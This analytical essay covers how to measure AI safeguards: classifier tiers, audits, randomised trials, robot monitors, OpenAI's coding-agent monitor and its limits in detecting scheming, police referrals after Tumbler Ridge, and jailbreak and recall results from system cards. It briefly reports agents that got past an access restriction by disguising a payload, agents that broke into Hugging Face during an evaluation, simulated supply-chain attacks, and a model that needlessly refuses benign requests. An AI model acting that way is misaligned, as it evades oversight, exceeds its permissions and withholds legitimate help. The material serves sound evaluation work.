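Differences between reviewers can help estimate what some of the stopped actions would have done. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that some decision-makers are stricter than others. If the operator assigns escalated actions to reviewers at random, lenient reviewers will let some actions run that strict ones would have stopped, and the operator can observe the outcomes. This method doesn't cover actions that the classifier blocks automatically.

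Experts can also estimate the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment prevented anyone from observing whether they would have recovered. It keeps these patients separate from those with known outcomes. A report on blocked actions should likewise separate estimated outcomes from observed ones, so that readers can see how much of the claimed benefit depends on reviewers' guesses.

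### Running silently and auditing the low tier

An operator can run the classifier silently, scoring every action but acting on none of the scores. The flagged actions still run, so the operator can see their outcomes. This adds no harm beyond that of the existing policy before launch, but it can lead to large losses after launch. In the coding agent's month, the loss is 250,000 units if every action is allowed and 68,600 under the three-tier policy, so a silent month would add a loss of 181,400 units if the classifier works as assumed.

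A silent run also can't show how anyone responds to a block, because it doesn't block anything. With real blocks, the agent may find a safer or more dangerous way to do the task, users may turn the checks off, and attackers may learn from what gets blocked.

To learn about the low tier, reviewers have to audit a random sample of it. Only 98 of its 980,000 actions are harmful, so they would need about 10,000 audits on average to find one, or about 12,500 if they recognise only 80% of harmful actions. At three minutes each, 10,000 audits would take 500 hours, compared with 300 hours for the earlier budget of 6,000 reviews.

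Even then, reviewers who recognise every harmful action have a 37% chance of finding none in 10,000 audits. They need about 30,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Such an audit provides information but directly prevents very little harm.

The operator can find more harm by auditing actions with higher scores more often. If the top tenth of the low tier contained half of its harmful actions, reviewers would find one harmful action in about 2,000 audits there. The analyst then has to reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some audits should still cover the actions with the lowest scores, because attackers who have learned to fool the classifier will receive those scores.

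### Randomising whether people see the score

The most direct way to measure the value of blocking is to let a random share of flagged actions run. If the operator exempted 1% of high-tier actions from blocking, 20 more actions a month would run, and six or seven of them would be harmful. That may be tolerable when the actions affect only test files, but not when they affect a customer database or help someone with a weapon. Randomising whether reviewers see the score is easier to justify, because a person still decides every case.

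Imai, Jiang and colleagues used this design in Dane County, Wisconsin, in what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risks that an arrested person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

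Court staff calculated the score for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't choose a case's group. The odd-numbered cases were in effect a silent run alongside the real one. The table covers the first year's cases, with 12 months of follow-up. A signature bond releases a defendant on a written promise to return, without payment.

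| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Signature bond | 705 (74.8%) | 705 (74.4%) |
| New criminal activity | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| Missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |

The score had little overall effect, but it might have made the judge stricter with risky defendants and more lenient with safe ones, and these changes could cancel out in the totals. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used a slightly updated version of the data and found that the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it.

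To find out whether the new decisions were better, they counted two kinds of mistake. One is releasing someone who then commits a crime, which the records show. The other is demanding cash bail from someone who would have committed none, which nobody can observe. Randomisation solves this, because the share of people who would commit no crime if released is the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge either correctly releases such people or needlessly demands bail from them, so

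change in needless bail = −(change in correct releases).

In the 2020 data, the judge released people who went on to offend in 211 of 943 cases without the score (22.4%) and 202 of 948 with it (21.3%). Correct releases rose from 494 (52.4%) to 503 (53.1%), so needless bail fell by about 0.7 points. The combined rate of these two mistakes fell by 1.7 points, with a rough 95% interval from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate improvement or deterioration.

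Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement. They also estimated that following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, mainly because it would have led to more needless bail. They call these results an illustration of the method because the data are interim. A single judge held all the hearings (Harvard, 2024), so other judges may respond differently.

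In a second trial, in four Utah counties, showing judges the score had a larger effect on decisions. Across 9,855 cases, judges released people without cash bail 18.3% of the time when they didn't see the score and 23.6% when they did. New criminal activity within two years was about 16.3% without the score and 17.1% with it, based on combining the figures Imai and colleagues give for each type of decision. The rough interval for the difference is from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 2.3. Showing the score spared about one person in 19 from cash bail, without a clear change in crime. A report that counted only reductions in crime would have missed this benefit.

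The coding agent's operator could show reviewers the score for a random half of the middle tier. Each half would contain about 126 harmful actions. If reviewers caught 80% without the score and 90% with it, they would miss about 25 harmful actions in one half and 13 in the other. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large in a month. Detecting an improvement to 85% would take at least four months. In both cases, someone would later have to establish which approved actions were harmful.

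The operator should randomise whole sessions or accounts, because a decision on one action affects what the agent does next. The Utah trial kept each defendant in the same group for every arrest. Reviewers who see the score in some cases may also apply what they learn to cases where they don't see it, which would make the measured effect too small. Randomising still gives much stronger evidence than Anthropic's production comparison, in which users chose between manual approval and auto mode.

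### Replaying cases in a simulator

A simulator can show how the same case turns out with and without an intervention. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used one to test monitors for robots. The robots ran on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. The researchers recorded 1,562 attempts at simulated tasks, 262 of which failed, and saved the complete state every few steps. They then ran 128,340 continuations from those saved states. In each, the robot either carried on or first performed a scripted recovery, such as letting go and pulling back.

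OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 attempts on the harder tasks. In 14 of those failures, the researchers found a moment from which carrying on would probably have succeeded at least half the time. They found such a moment in 33 failures if the robot switched to the scripted recovery instead, and in 34 if it could do either. In the other 32, even a perfectly timed alarm could not have made success likely with either response. The recovery could also make success less likely. In one test of a deliberately weakened robot, it lowered the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

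The researchers also asked whether it pays to stop at an alarm, reset the robot and start again. They compared this with never intervening and gave a reset a cost of one. The false positive rate at which the two policies cost the same is

(failures / successes) × (average saving per failure / cost of a false alarm).

On the harder tasks, a failed attempt by OpenVLA-OFT ran for 220 steps, equivalent to about 0.23 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.2 resets, because the robot had to reset and repeat a task it would have finished. Successes outnumbered failures by more than six to one. Even a monitor that detected every failure at the first step would therefore waste more time than it saved if it interrupted more than about 3% of successful attempts.

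Real monitors had much less room for error. One that counted steps since the robot last made progress caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but not until step 133 on average. Detecting them this late lowered its break-even rate to 1.0%. The researchers had tuned it for a 5% false positive rate, but the rate on new data was 7.25%. Using it required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.14.

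For the two robot models at full strength, the researchers couldn't show that any monitor cost less than never intervening. Across all the robots tested, five measures of detection and timing favoured the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost comparison favoured them in none of 15. The usual measures were also inflated because every failure lasted 220 steps, so a score that only counted how long an attempt had lasted had a perfect AUROC.

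Intervening may still help in some settings. In separate tests on weakened robots, which failed more often, one monitor led to a lower loss than never intervening in three of six evaluations. Responding with the scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra loss by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a benefit for the full-strength models. Every failure in the study was a timeout that only wasted time, whereas a coding agent can destroy things.

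The same calculation favours the coding agent's classifier. Its high tier contains 650 harmful actions at 250 units each and 1,350 harmless ones at 10 units each. Blocking the tier therefore produces a smaller total loss than never intervening if at least one in twelve correct blocks prevents the harm. The operator only needs to know that the share is clearly above one in twelve.

A replay is useful only if it reproduces the original. All 3,000 of the researchers' replay checks matched the recorded movements exactly, but they found in a further test that some continuations had received the wrong sensor noise and had to rerun them. An operator can similarly restore a copy of a coding agent's files, but it is harder to restore an outside company's server or reproduce a customer's reaction to an email.

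### Guardrails that predict consequences

Some guardrails for language-model agents use a second model to predict an action's consequences. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts with four agents on two benchmarks, one of digital office work and one of simulated household tasks. They ran each agent without forecasts, with forecasts it could request but was free to ignore, and with compulsory checks that sent risky actions back for revision.

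| Agent | Office safety score, no forecasts | Optional forecasts | Compulsory checks | Household tasks confirmed safe and successful, no forecasts | Compulsory checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

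Compulsory checks raised the office safety score of all four agents, but on household tasks only Gemini clearly improved. The checks also increased text processing to about six times as much on office work and three times as much on household tasks. The office completion score fell by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Some of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

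As a control, the researchers then replaced the forecasts with useless ones. With irrelevant text in place of the forecasts, Qwen's office safety score was 3.5 points higher, while its completion score fell by 10.5 points. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does little breaks few rules, so a higher safety score alone doesn't show that the forecasts were useful.

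Accurate information about the next step wasn't enough to prevent harm either. When Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system and gave Qwen the actual result, its safety score was 84.7, about the same as with forecasts. Later actions could still cause harm. The forecasts often missed risks several steps ahead, even where their overall accuracy looked good.

An operator could run a similar placebo test by randomly blocking as many actions as the classifier does. Beating random blocks is only a minimum requirement, because even a bad monitor can do it. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues deliberately made one robot monitor worse by reversing its scores, and it still beat random alarms in all four tests, although it never beat doing nothing.

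### What an alarm policy must declare

Measuring an alarm's value requires a fixed alarm policy, but developers often report only a score. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) lists eight things a developer has to declare.

| Item | What it covers | Coding agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the score predicts | Deleting data without permission |
| Observability | What another monitor could see at that moment | The conversation and commands so far |
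| Identity | Which cases must not be in both training and test data | Actions from one session |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the score | Before the command runs |
| Unit | What counts as one case for false alarms | A session |
| Comparator | The monitor it has to beat | A classifier that reads only text |
| Calibration | The data and rule that set the cut point | Harmless sessions from last month |
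| Cost | Delay, computing, reviewers' time and losses from intervening | Three minutes per review |

The rate of false flags can be very different when measured per session instead of per action. The coding agent's classifier flags 1.9% of harmless actions. If flags were independent, 62% of harmless sessions with 50 actions would contain at least one. A user who has to stop for each flag would care more about the session rate.

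Calibration needs enough independent harmless cases. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most α, a developer using Gao's method needs at least

log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

of them. That is 59 for a 5% limit and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. With the minimum number, the cut point has to be the highest score among them, which may be too high to catch much harm.

Gao applied the list to probes, which read a language model's internal activations, in four settings. Monitors that combined a probe with other evidence predicted high-stakes prompts with an AUROC of 0.957 and refusals with an AUROC of 0.935. At thresholds meant to keep false positives below 5%, they caught 64% of the high-stakes prompts and 72% of the refusals.

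The third setting, AgentDojo, tests whether agents obey prompt injections. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% cut point it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The two main activation-based monitors had false positive rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at cut points meant to keep the rate to at most 10%. The fourth setting, in which agents used a website, had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few for even a 10% limit. Gao's method therefore set no cut point, and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao doesn't count the absence of false alarms as a success.

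No monitor met Gao's conditions for a valid alarm policy in any of the four settings. The tests were small, and the two agent tests used a single 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that probes fail in general. Gao also didn't measure reviewers' workload, the drawbacks of blocking or the benefit of intervening. A monitor that met every condition would still need a trial or a replay to show that its alarms reduced harm.

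## What do reports on escalation to investigators and police show?

AI developers rarely publish what happens after a classifier passes a case to a person. OpenAI has given partial counts for two such systems. One monitors the coding agents that OpenAI's own staff use and alerts internal investigators. The other looks for ChatGPT users who may be planning violence, and a few of those cases reach the police.

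### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI described the agent monitor in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it runs on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and reviews the messages, reasoning, commands and results from an agent's entire session. It checks for actions that conflict with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it categorizes what it finds, rates its severity and alerts the investigators.

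The monitor read tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from tests in which staff provoked misbehaviour. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly and consistently works towards a goal that nobody gave it.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. At least one investigation led to a change. After an "Access is denied" error, an agent tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and building a payload in small steps, then settled on a permitted method. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop, and IT Brief UK doesn't report how large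 the drop was. This case is the best evidence in the account that an alert changed anything.

The monitor reads each session after it ends, so it can't prevent harm during that session. OpenAI says a faster version might eventually check actions before they run.

### Reading a count of zero in the top tier

The top tier would be empty if OpenAI's agents didn't scheme, but also if the monitor overlooked their schemes or rated them as moderate. How strongly the zero count suggests an absence of scheming therefore depends on the monitor's recall, the share r of real schemes that it gives the top rating. If schemes are independent of each other, the chance that k schemes all escape that rating is (1 − r)^k. The table shows the largest k for which this chance is at least 5%.

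| Recall on schemes | Schemes compatible with a count of zero |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

Finding zero schemes would be excellent news if the monitor's recall were 90%, but with recall of 1% it could have missed hundreds. The calculation doesn't use the number of trajectories, so knowing that there were "tens of millions" doesn't help estimate how many schemes occurred in those five months. It only helps turn that estimate into a rate. The assumption of independence is also generous, because if one version of a model could hide something from the monitor, it could probably do so in every session.

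OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in ordinary traffic. It reports a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but says the test is easier for the monitor than real use in several respects. The monitor can therefore recognise some sabotage, but its recall in real use could be far lower.

The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This measures recall only on misbehaviour that employees notice, which presumably tends to be conspicuous, such as a deleted file or a strange message. If employees reported ten cases, flagging all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with recall as low as 74% on such cases. With 100 reports, the lower bound would be 97%. Employ reports are still the natural comparison, because OpenAI would have relied on them to learn of incidents without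 the monitor. The monitor found everything employees reported and more, so it improves on that practice, though by an unknown amount.

Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, is not monitored. If the total was 20 million trajectories, up to 20,000 could have gone unmonitored. At the average alert rate, these would have produced one moderate alert, so the gap matters only if agents misbehave much more often in those set-ups or if somebody chooses one to avoid the monitor.

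Precision is just as uncertain. If 700 of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from tests and investigators confirmed 60 of the other 300, precision in ordinary work would be 20%. Counting every test as a correct alert would raise it to 76%. IT Brief UK gives none of the figures below, which would complete the tier table.

| Missing figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Alerts at each level, without the tests | How often real work triggers an alert |
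| Real alerts that investigators confirmed | Precision at each level |
| Misbehaviour in a random sample of sessions without an alert | How much the monitor misses |
| Planted schemes, and the level each one got | Whether the top level ever triggers when it should |
| Number of cases that employees reported | How much weight the perfect overlap deserves |
| What OpenAI did after each alert | How many decisions changed |

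The random sample would take the most work, as it did for the low tier of the invented coding agent. Planted schemes take less work, and the zero can't be interpreted without them.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Citing people familiar with the matter, The Wall Street Journal first reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account. 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a Hungarian summary of that reporting, adds that some of them feared real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided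 not to, but OpenAI banned the account.

On 10 February 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people at a home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide.

OpenAI's criterion for telling the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Sixteen days after the attack, its vice-president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had then considered both a ban and a referral, but had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O’Leary, 2026).

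The classifier caught this case, so a recall figure and a count of banned accounts would both include it as a success. The failure came at a later cut point, where people decided whether to call the police as well as ban the user. Canada's culture minister, Marc Miller, called it "fundamentally a human error", as Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge* reports. That may be unfair to the reviewers, because if they applied the criterion correctly, the error was in the criterion. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers or the criterion were at fault, because they haven't seen the messages. The attorney general of British Columbia, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

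The ban also didn't stop the attacker from having a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the attacker's name became public, because its system for spotting returning offenders had missed it. The letter doesn't say what the attacker used the account for.

It is also uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The local police already knew the attacker. According to 444, officers had visited the home several times over mental health problems and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report about the messages might have led them to take the guns away again, or it might have added little to what they already knew.

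### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without typing the target, the means and the timing into ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of its automated systems' thresholds. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

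That last statement is weak evidence for the new criteria, because any sufficiently loose rule would catch this account, including one that referred every violent message. The important figure is the number of other accounts that OpenAI would refer to the police under the new criteria. OpenAI could find out by applying both the old and new criteria to the accounts it flagged in 2025, and could publish the reclassification table.

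Such an exercise could also have had practical value. The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. If it did, reviewing accounts banned under the old criteria might have led OpenAI to report this one to the police in time, but the letter doesn't mention any such review.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes how the company escalates cases. Automated systems flag a conversation or account. Trained staff read it in context and dismiss it, ban the user or send it for closer review. A small number of cases get an in-depth investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk. In October the company announced a milder response. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI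 may pause the account after several such chats (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Mistakenly ending a chat does far less damage than mistakenly sending the police to someone's home, so OpenAI can reasonably end chats at a much lower probability of harm.

### Why most referrals would be false alarms

Mass violence is so rare that even a very accurate system would mostly refer people who weren't going to attack anyone. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, and in one quarter 50 of them are planning an attack that they will carry out unless somebody stops them. The classifier flags 45 of the 50 planners and one in 10,000 of the other users, which is about 50,000 people. Reviewers read every flagged account. Under a strict criterion, they refer 36 planners and about 500 other people. Under a looser one, they refer 42 planners and about 2,500 other people.

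| Group | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 499,999,950 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 45 | 50,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred, strict criterion | 36 | 500 | 6.7% |
| Referred, looser criterion | 42 | 2,500 | 1.7% |

The reviewers with the strict criterion clear 99 of every 100 harmless people whose messages the classifier flagged, which is implausibly good, yet about 14 of every 15 referrals are false alarms. For half the referrals to be right, the system would have to wrongly refer only one harmless user in 14 million, instead of one in a million, without missing more planners.

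Loosening the criterion finds six more planners and refers 2,000 more harmless people to the police, or about 333 for each additional planner. The average under the looser criterion is about 60 false referrals per planner, which understates the effect of loosening it.

The result also depends heavily on what a referral is meant to predict. If the target includes anyone who poses a serious threat of violence, such as a stalker, there may be 5,000 such users instead of 50. With the same error rates and the strict criterion, reviewers would refer 3,600 of them and the same 500 others, so 88% of referrals would be correct. A company could therefore report very low or very high precision for similar work, and a precision figure means little unless the report defines a correct referral. OpenAI's criterion is a risk of harm, and a person can pose a credible risk without ever acting on it.

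### The dispute over the threshold

British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California because it says the company should have told the police. Global News' *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* quotes a statement in which Sharma said, "There are serious concerns about OpenAI's failure to notify law enforcement". Seven affected families have also sued, claiming that OpenAI could and should have prevented the attack. No court has tested their claims. Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*.

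They argue that a missed attack, which can kill many people, is far worse than an unpleasant and needless police visit, and that OpenAI may be the only one to have seen the warning. The employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 had read the messages and thought the danger might be real. OpenAI conceded part of this argument when it revised its criteria, since a rule that requires a stated plan will miss people who don't state one.

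CGTN (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told The Verge the company wants to balance privacy with public safety and avoid the unintended consequences of overly broad referrals. The company also says it weighs the distress that unwarranted police involvement can cause people and their families. OpenAI has a commercial interest in limiting referrals, because users who expect their chats to reach the police may stop using the product. But the worry about privacy isn't only commercial. In the invented example, staff read the private messages of about 50,000 harmless people in a quarter, whichever criterion they apply afterwards.

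A referral can lead to weeks of detention for someone whose guilt nobody has established. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, relays news reports about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to the detention of an innocent man. Either outcome is more serious than the brief, harmless visit that the argument for a lower threshold tends to assume.

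Both sides could accept the invented figures and still disagree, because the choice depends on how many false referrals they would accept to prevent one attack and how often the police can prevent one. If the police stop half of the attacks they hear about, the looser criterion adds about 667 false referrals for each additional attack prevented. It is therefore the better choice for someone who would accept a thousand, but not for someone who would accept only a hundred. Both should prefer the strict criterion to making no referrals, because it produces only about 28 false referrals for each attack prevented.

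Solomon has been cautious about settling the matter by law. In April he said that "hard cases make bad laws" and that he wanted to see OpenAI's information first. He complained that the government couldn't see inside "the black box of their enforcement threshold". At the time, Canada's AI Safety Institute was still negotiating over what OpenAI would show it.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September and said that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that OpenAI didn't say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users and conversations it had drawn them from.

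The count therefore measures activity, and a rise next quarter could mean more violence, more users, a looser criterion or a more sensitive classifier. The company supported its claim about disrupted plots with links to two news reports, one on the Brazilian farmer and one on a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian case can't be one of the 200 because the authorities arrested the man before the quarter began. He left custody on 13 August after 54 days, which puts the arrest around 20 June if they held him without a break.

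Two chosen cases also can't show what happened in the rest, and OpenAI may often not know, because the police have no general duty to tell a company what they found. But OpenAI could ask each agency whether officers already knew the person, whether they found weapons or other evidence of a plan, and whether they took any action. The answers could support a claim that a report prevented harm, but they would rarely prove it.

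OpenAI already publishes exact counts for other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation between January and June 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for data. OpenAI's first six-monthly report on community safety, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026 and should include data on how well the safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't promised to publish referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ended.

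A useful report would give the number of accounts flagged, read by a person, banned, investigated in depth and referred to police. It would also look for attackers whom the company missed. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account by searching for a name after the attack. It could do the same for everyone charged with a serious attack, and report how many had used ChatGPT, how many of those its systems had flagged beforehand and how many it had referred. This would be the first measurement of recall on the attacks that referrals are meant to prevent, though the sample would be small and would leave out attackers who never mentioned their plans.

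## How does such evidence bear on releasing, restricting or withholding a model?

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm would remain with its safeguards in place:

expected remaining harm = harmful attempts × share missed × harm from each.

In the coding agent's month, the classifier allows 98 of the 1,000 harmful actions. Another 252 fall in the middle tier, where reviewers who catch 80% miss about 50. In total, about 148 harmful actions, or 14.8%, get through. The table shows how this total changes when the other factors change.

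| Situation | Harmful attempts | Share missed | Harmful actions that run | Harm from each | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original month | 1,000 | 14.8% | 148 | 250 | 37,100 |
| Ten times as many attempts | 10,000 | 14.8% | 1,480 | 250 | 371,000 |
| Better classifier, more capable model | 1,000 | 7.4% | 74 | 1,000 | 74,200 |

A release decision needs absolute numbers, because harm can grow even when recall stays the same or improves. With ten times as many attempts and the same tier shares, recall is unchanged but about 1,480 harmful actions run. A release to new users can easily have that effect, as can a change of default like Anthropic's with auto mode. In the last row, the classifier misses half as many harmful actions as before, but the remaining harm doubles because each action by the new model does four times the damage.

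The share missed may also rise with traffic. If all traffic grew tenfold, the middle tier would contain 180,000 actions. If reviewers could still read only 18,000 of them, picked at random, they would catch about 200 of the tier's 2,520 harmful actions. If the unread actions still ran, about 3,300 harmful actions would get through in total, 22 times as many as before.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a simulation of internal coding tasks, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73. Astra's rate is less than half of Sol's, but Astra would draw as many serious flags as Sol if people gave it 2.15 times as many tasks.

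Withholding a model doesn't prevent harm that attackers could do with another one, so OpenAI tries to assess how much its models add to what attackers could already do. Withholding a model also doesn't prevent harm from the developer's own use of it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Testing with and without the classifier

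A good test result with the classifier on can mean that the model is harmless or that the classifier blocked its harmful outputs. This matters because an attacker who gets around the classifier can use any harmful capabilities the model has. Running the same test without and then with the classifier shows what the model could do on its own and what harm still gets through. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of OpenAI's rules, describes a similar requirement to test models before and after mitigation.

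In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for jailbreaks that work on many different requests. It then tried the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, original safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

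The jailbreak hardly weakened the model, so almost all the protection came from the safeguards. The 10% result is more informative than the 0% result. OpenAI made the further fixes after seeing this attack, so the 0% is weak evidence about attacks it hasn't seen.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off but did not run the comparison with them on. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other software depends on. The rates were 29.2% of runs for a pre-release Astra and 6.3% for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026).

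In a report on an earlier incident, AISI explains that it turns such classifiers off to find out what a model can do, and that its test conditions don't match those of public release. The 29.2% is therefore Astra's rate without classifiers and doesn't measure their effect. If they stopped 78% of these attacks, Astra with classifiers would complete about as many as Sol without them. If they stopped 10%, about a quarter of runs would still end in an attack. AISI could measure the effect by repeating the simulations with the classifiers on. Running the classifiers over the recorded attacks would take less work, but wouldn't show what Astra does after a block.

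Based on retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one incident, and the agents had no chance to react to the safeguards.

### What system cards report about classifiers

OpenAI checks conversations for biological and cyber misuse in two stages. A fast classifier flags messages about either subject, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether to block the answer. For higher-risk uses, a probe can also pause an answer while a separate check runs. The GPT-5.6 card gives the recall of the whole system.

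| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 71.6% | 81.0% | 81.6% |

Overall recall is higher than recall for prompts or answers alone, so a case presumably counts as caught if either its prompt or its answer is flagged. If the two checks missed cases independently, overall recall would be 98.7% for biology and 94.6% for cybersecurity. The actual figures are lower, so the checks tend to miss the same cases. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as answers adds only 0.6 percentage points to recall.

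The same overlap could affect other layers of protection. Sol gave an unsafe answer to 5.7% of severe biology prompts, and the monitor missed 5.2% of its own test cases. About three in 1,000 harmful requests would get past both if those failures were independent, but about 52 would if they coincided. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to reduce this overlap. Only a test of the whole system can show how well this works, especially since the two rates come from different test sets.

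The recall table also has no false positive rates, so it doesn't show how much harmless work the monitor blocks. OpenAI built the test set from borderline real conversations, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples, and had experts and employees check them. Recall on these hard cases may be lower than on ordinary misuse, so the monitor's 18.4% miss rate on cyber cases can't be used directly in the remaining-harm formula.

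OpenAI's system card for Astra describes an outside test that covers both kinds of error. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent harmful and benign requests to the model with its safeguards on.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol but refused almost five times as many benign ones. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, then over a million requests Astra would correctly refuse 167 more than Sol and needlessly refuse about 37,000 more, or roughly 220 for each additional correct refusal. That would be worthwhile if the correct refusal might prevent an epidemic, but not if the request was only mildly risky. The test can't isolate the classifiers' effect, because it also counts refusals by the model, including vague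 answers that a jury of models judged to be refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also describes tests of Sol's biological capabilities with OpenAI's filters disabled.

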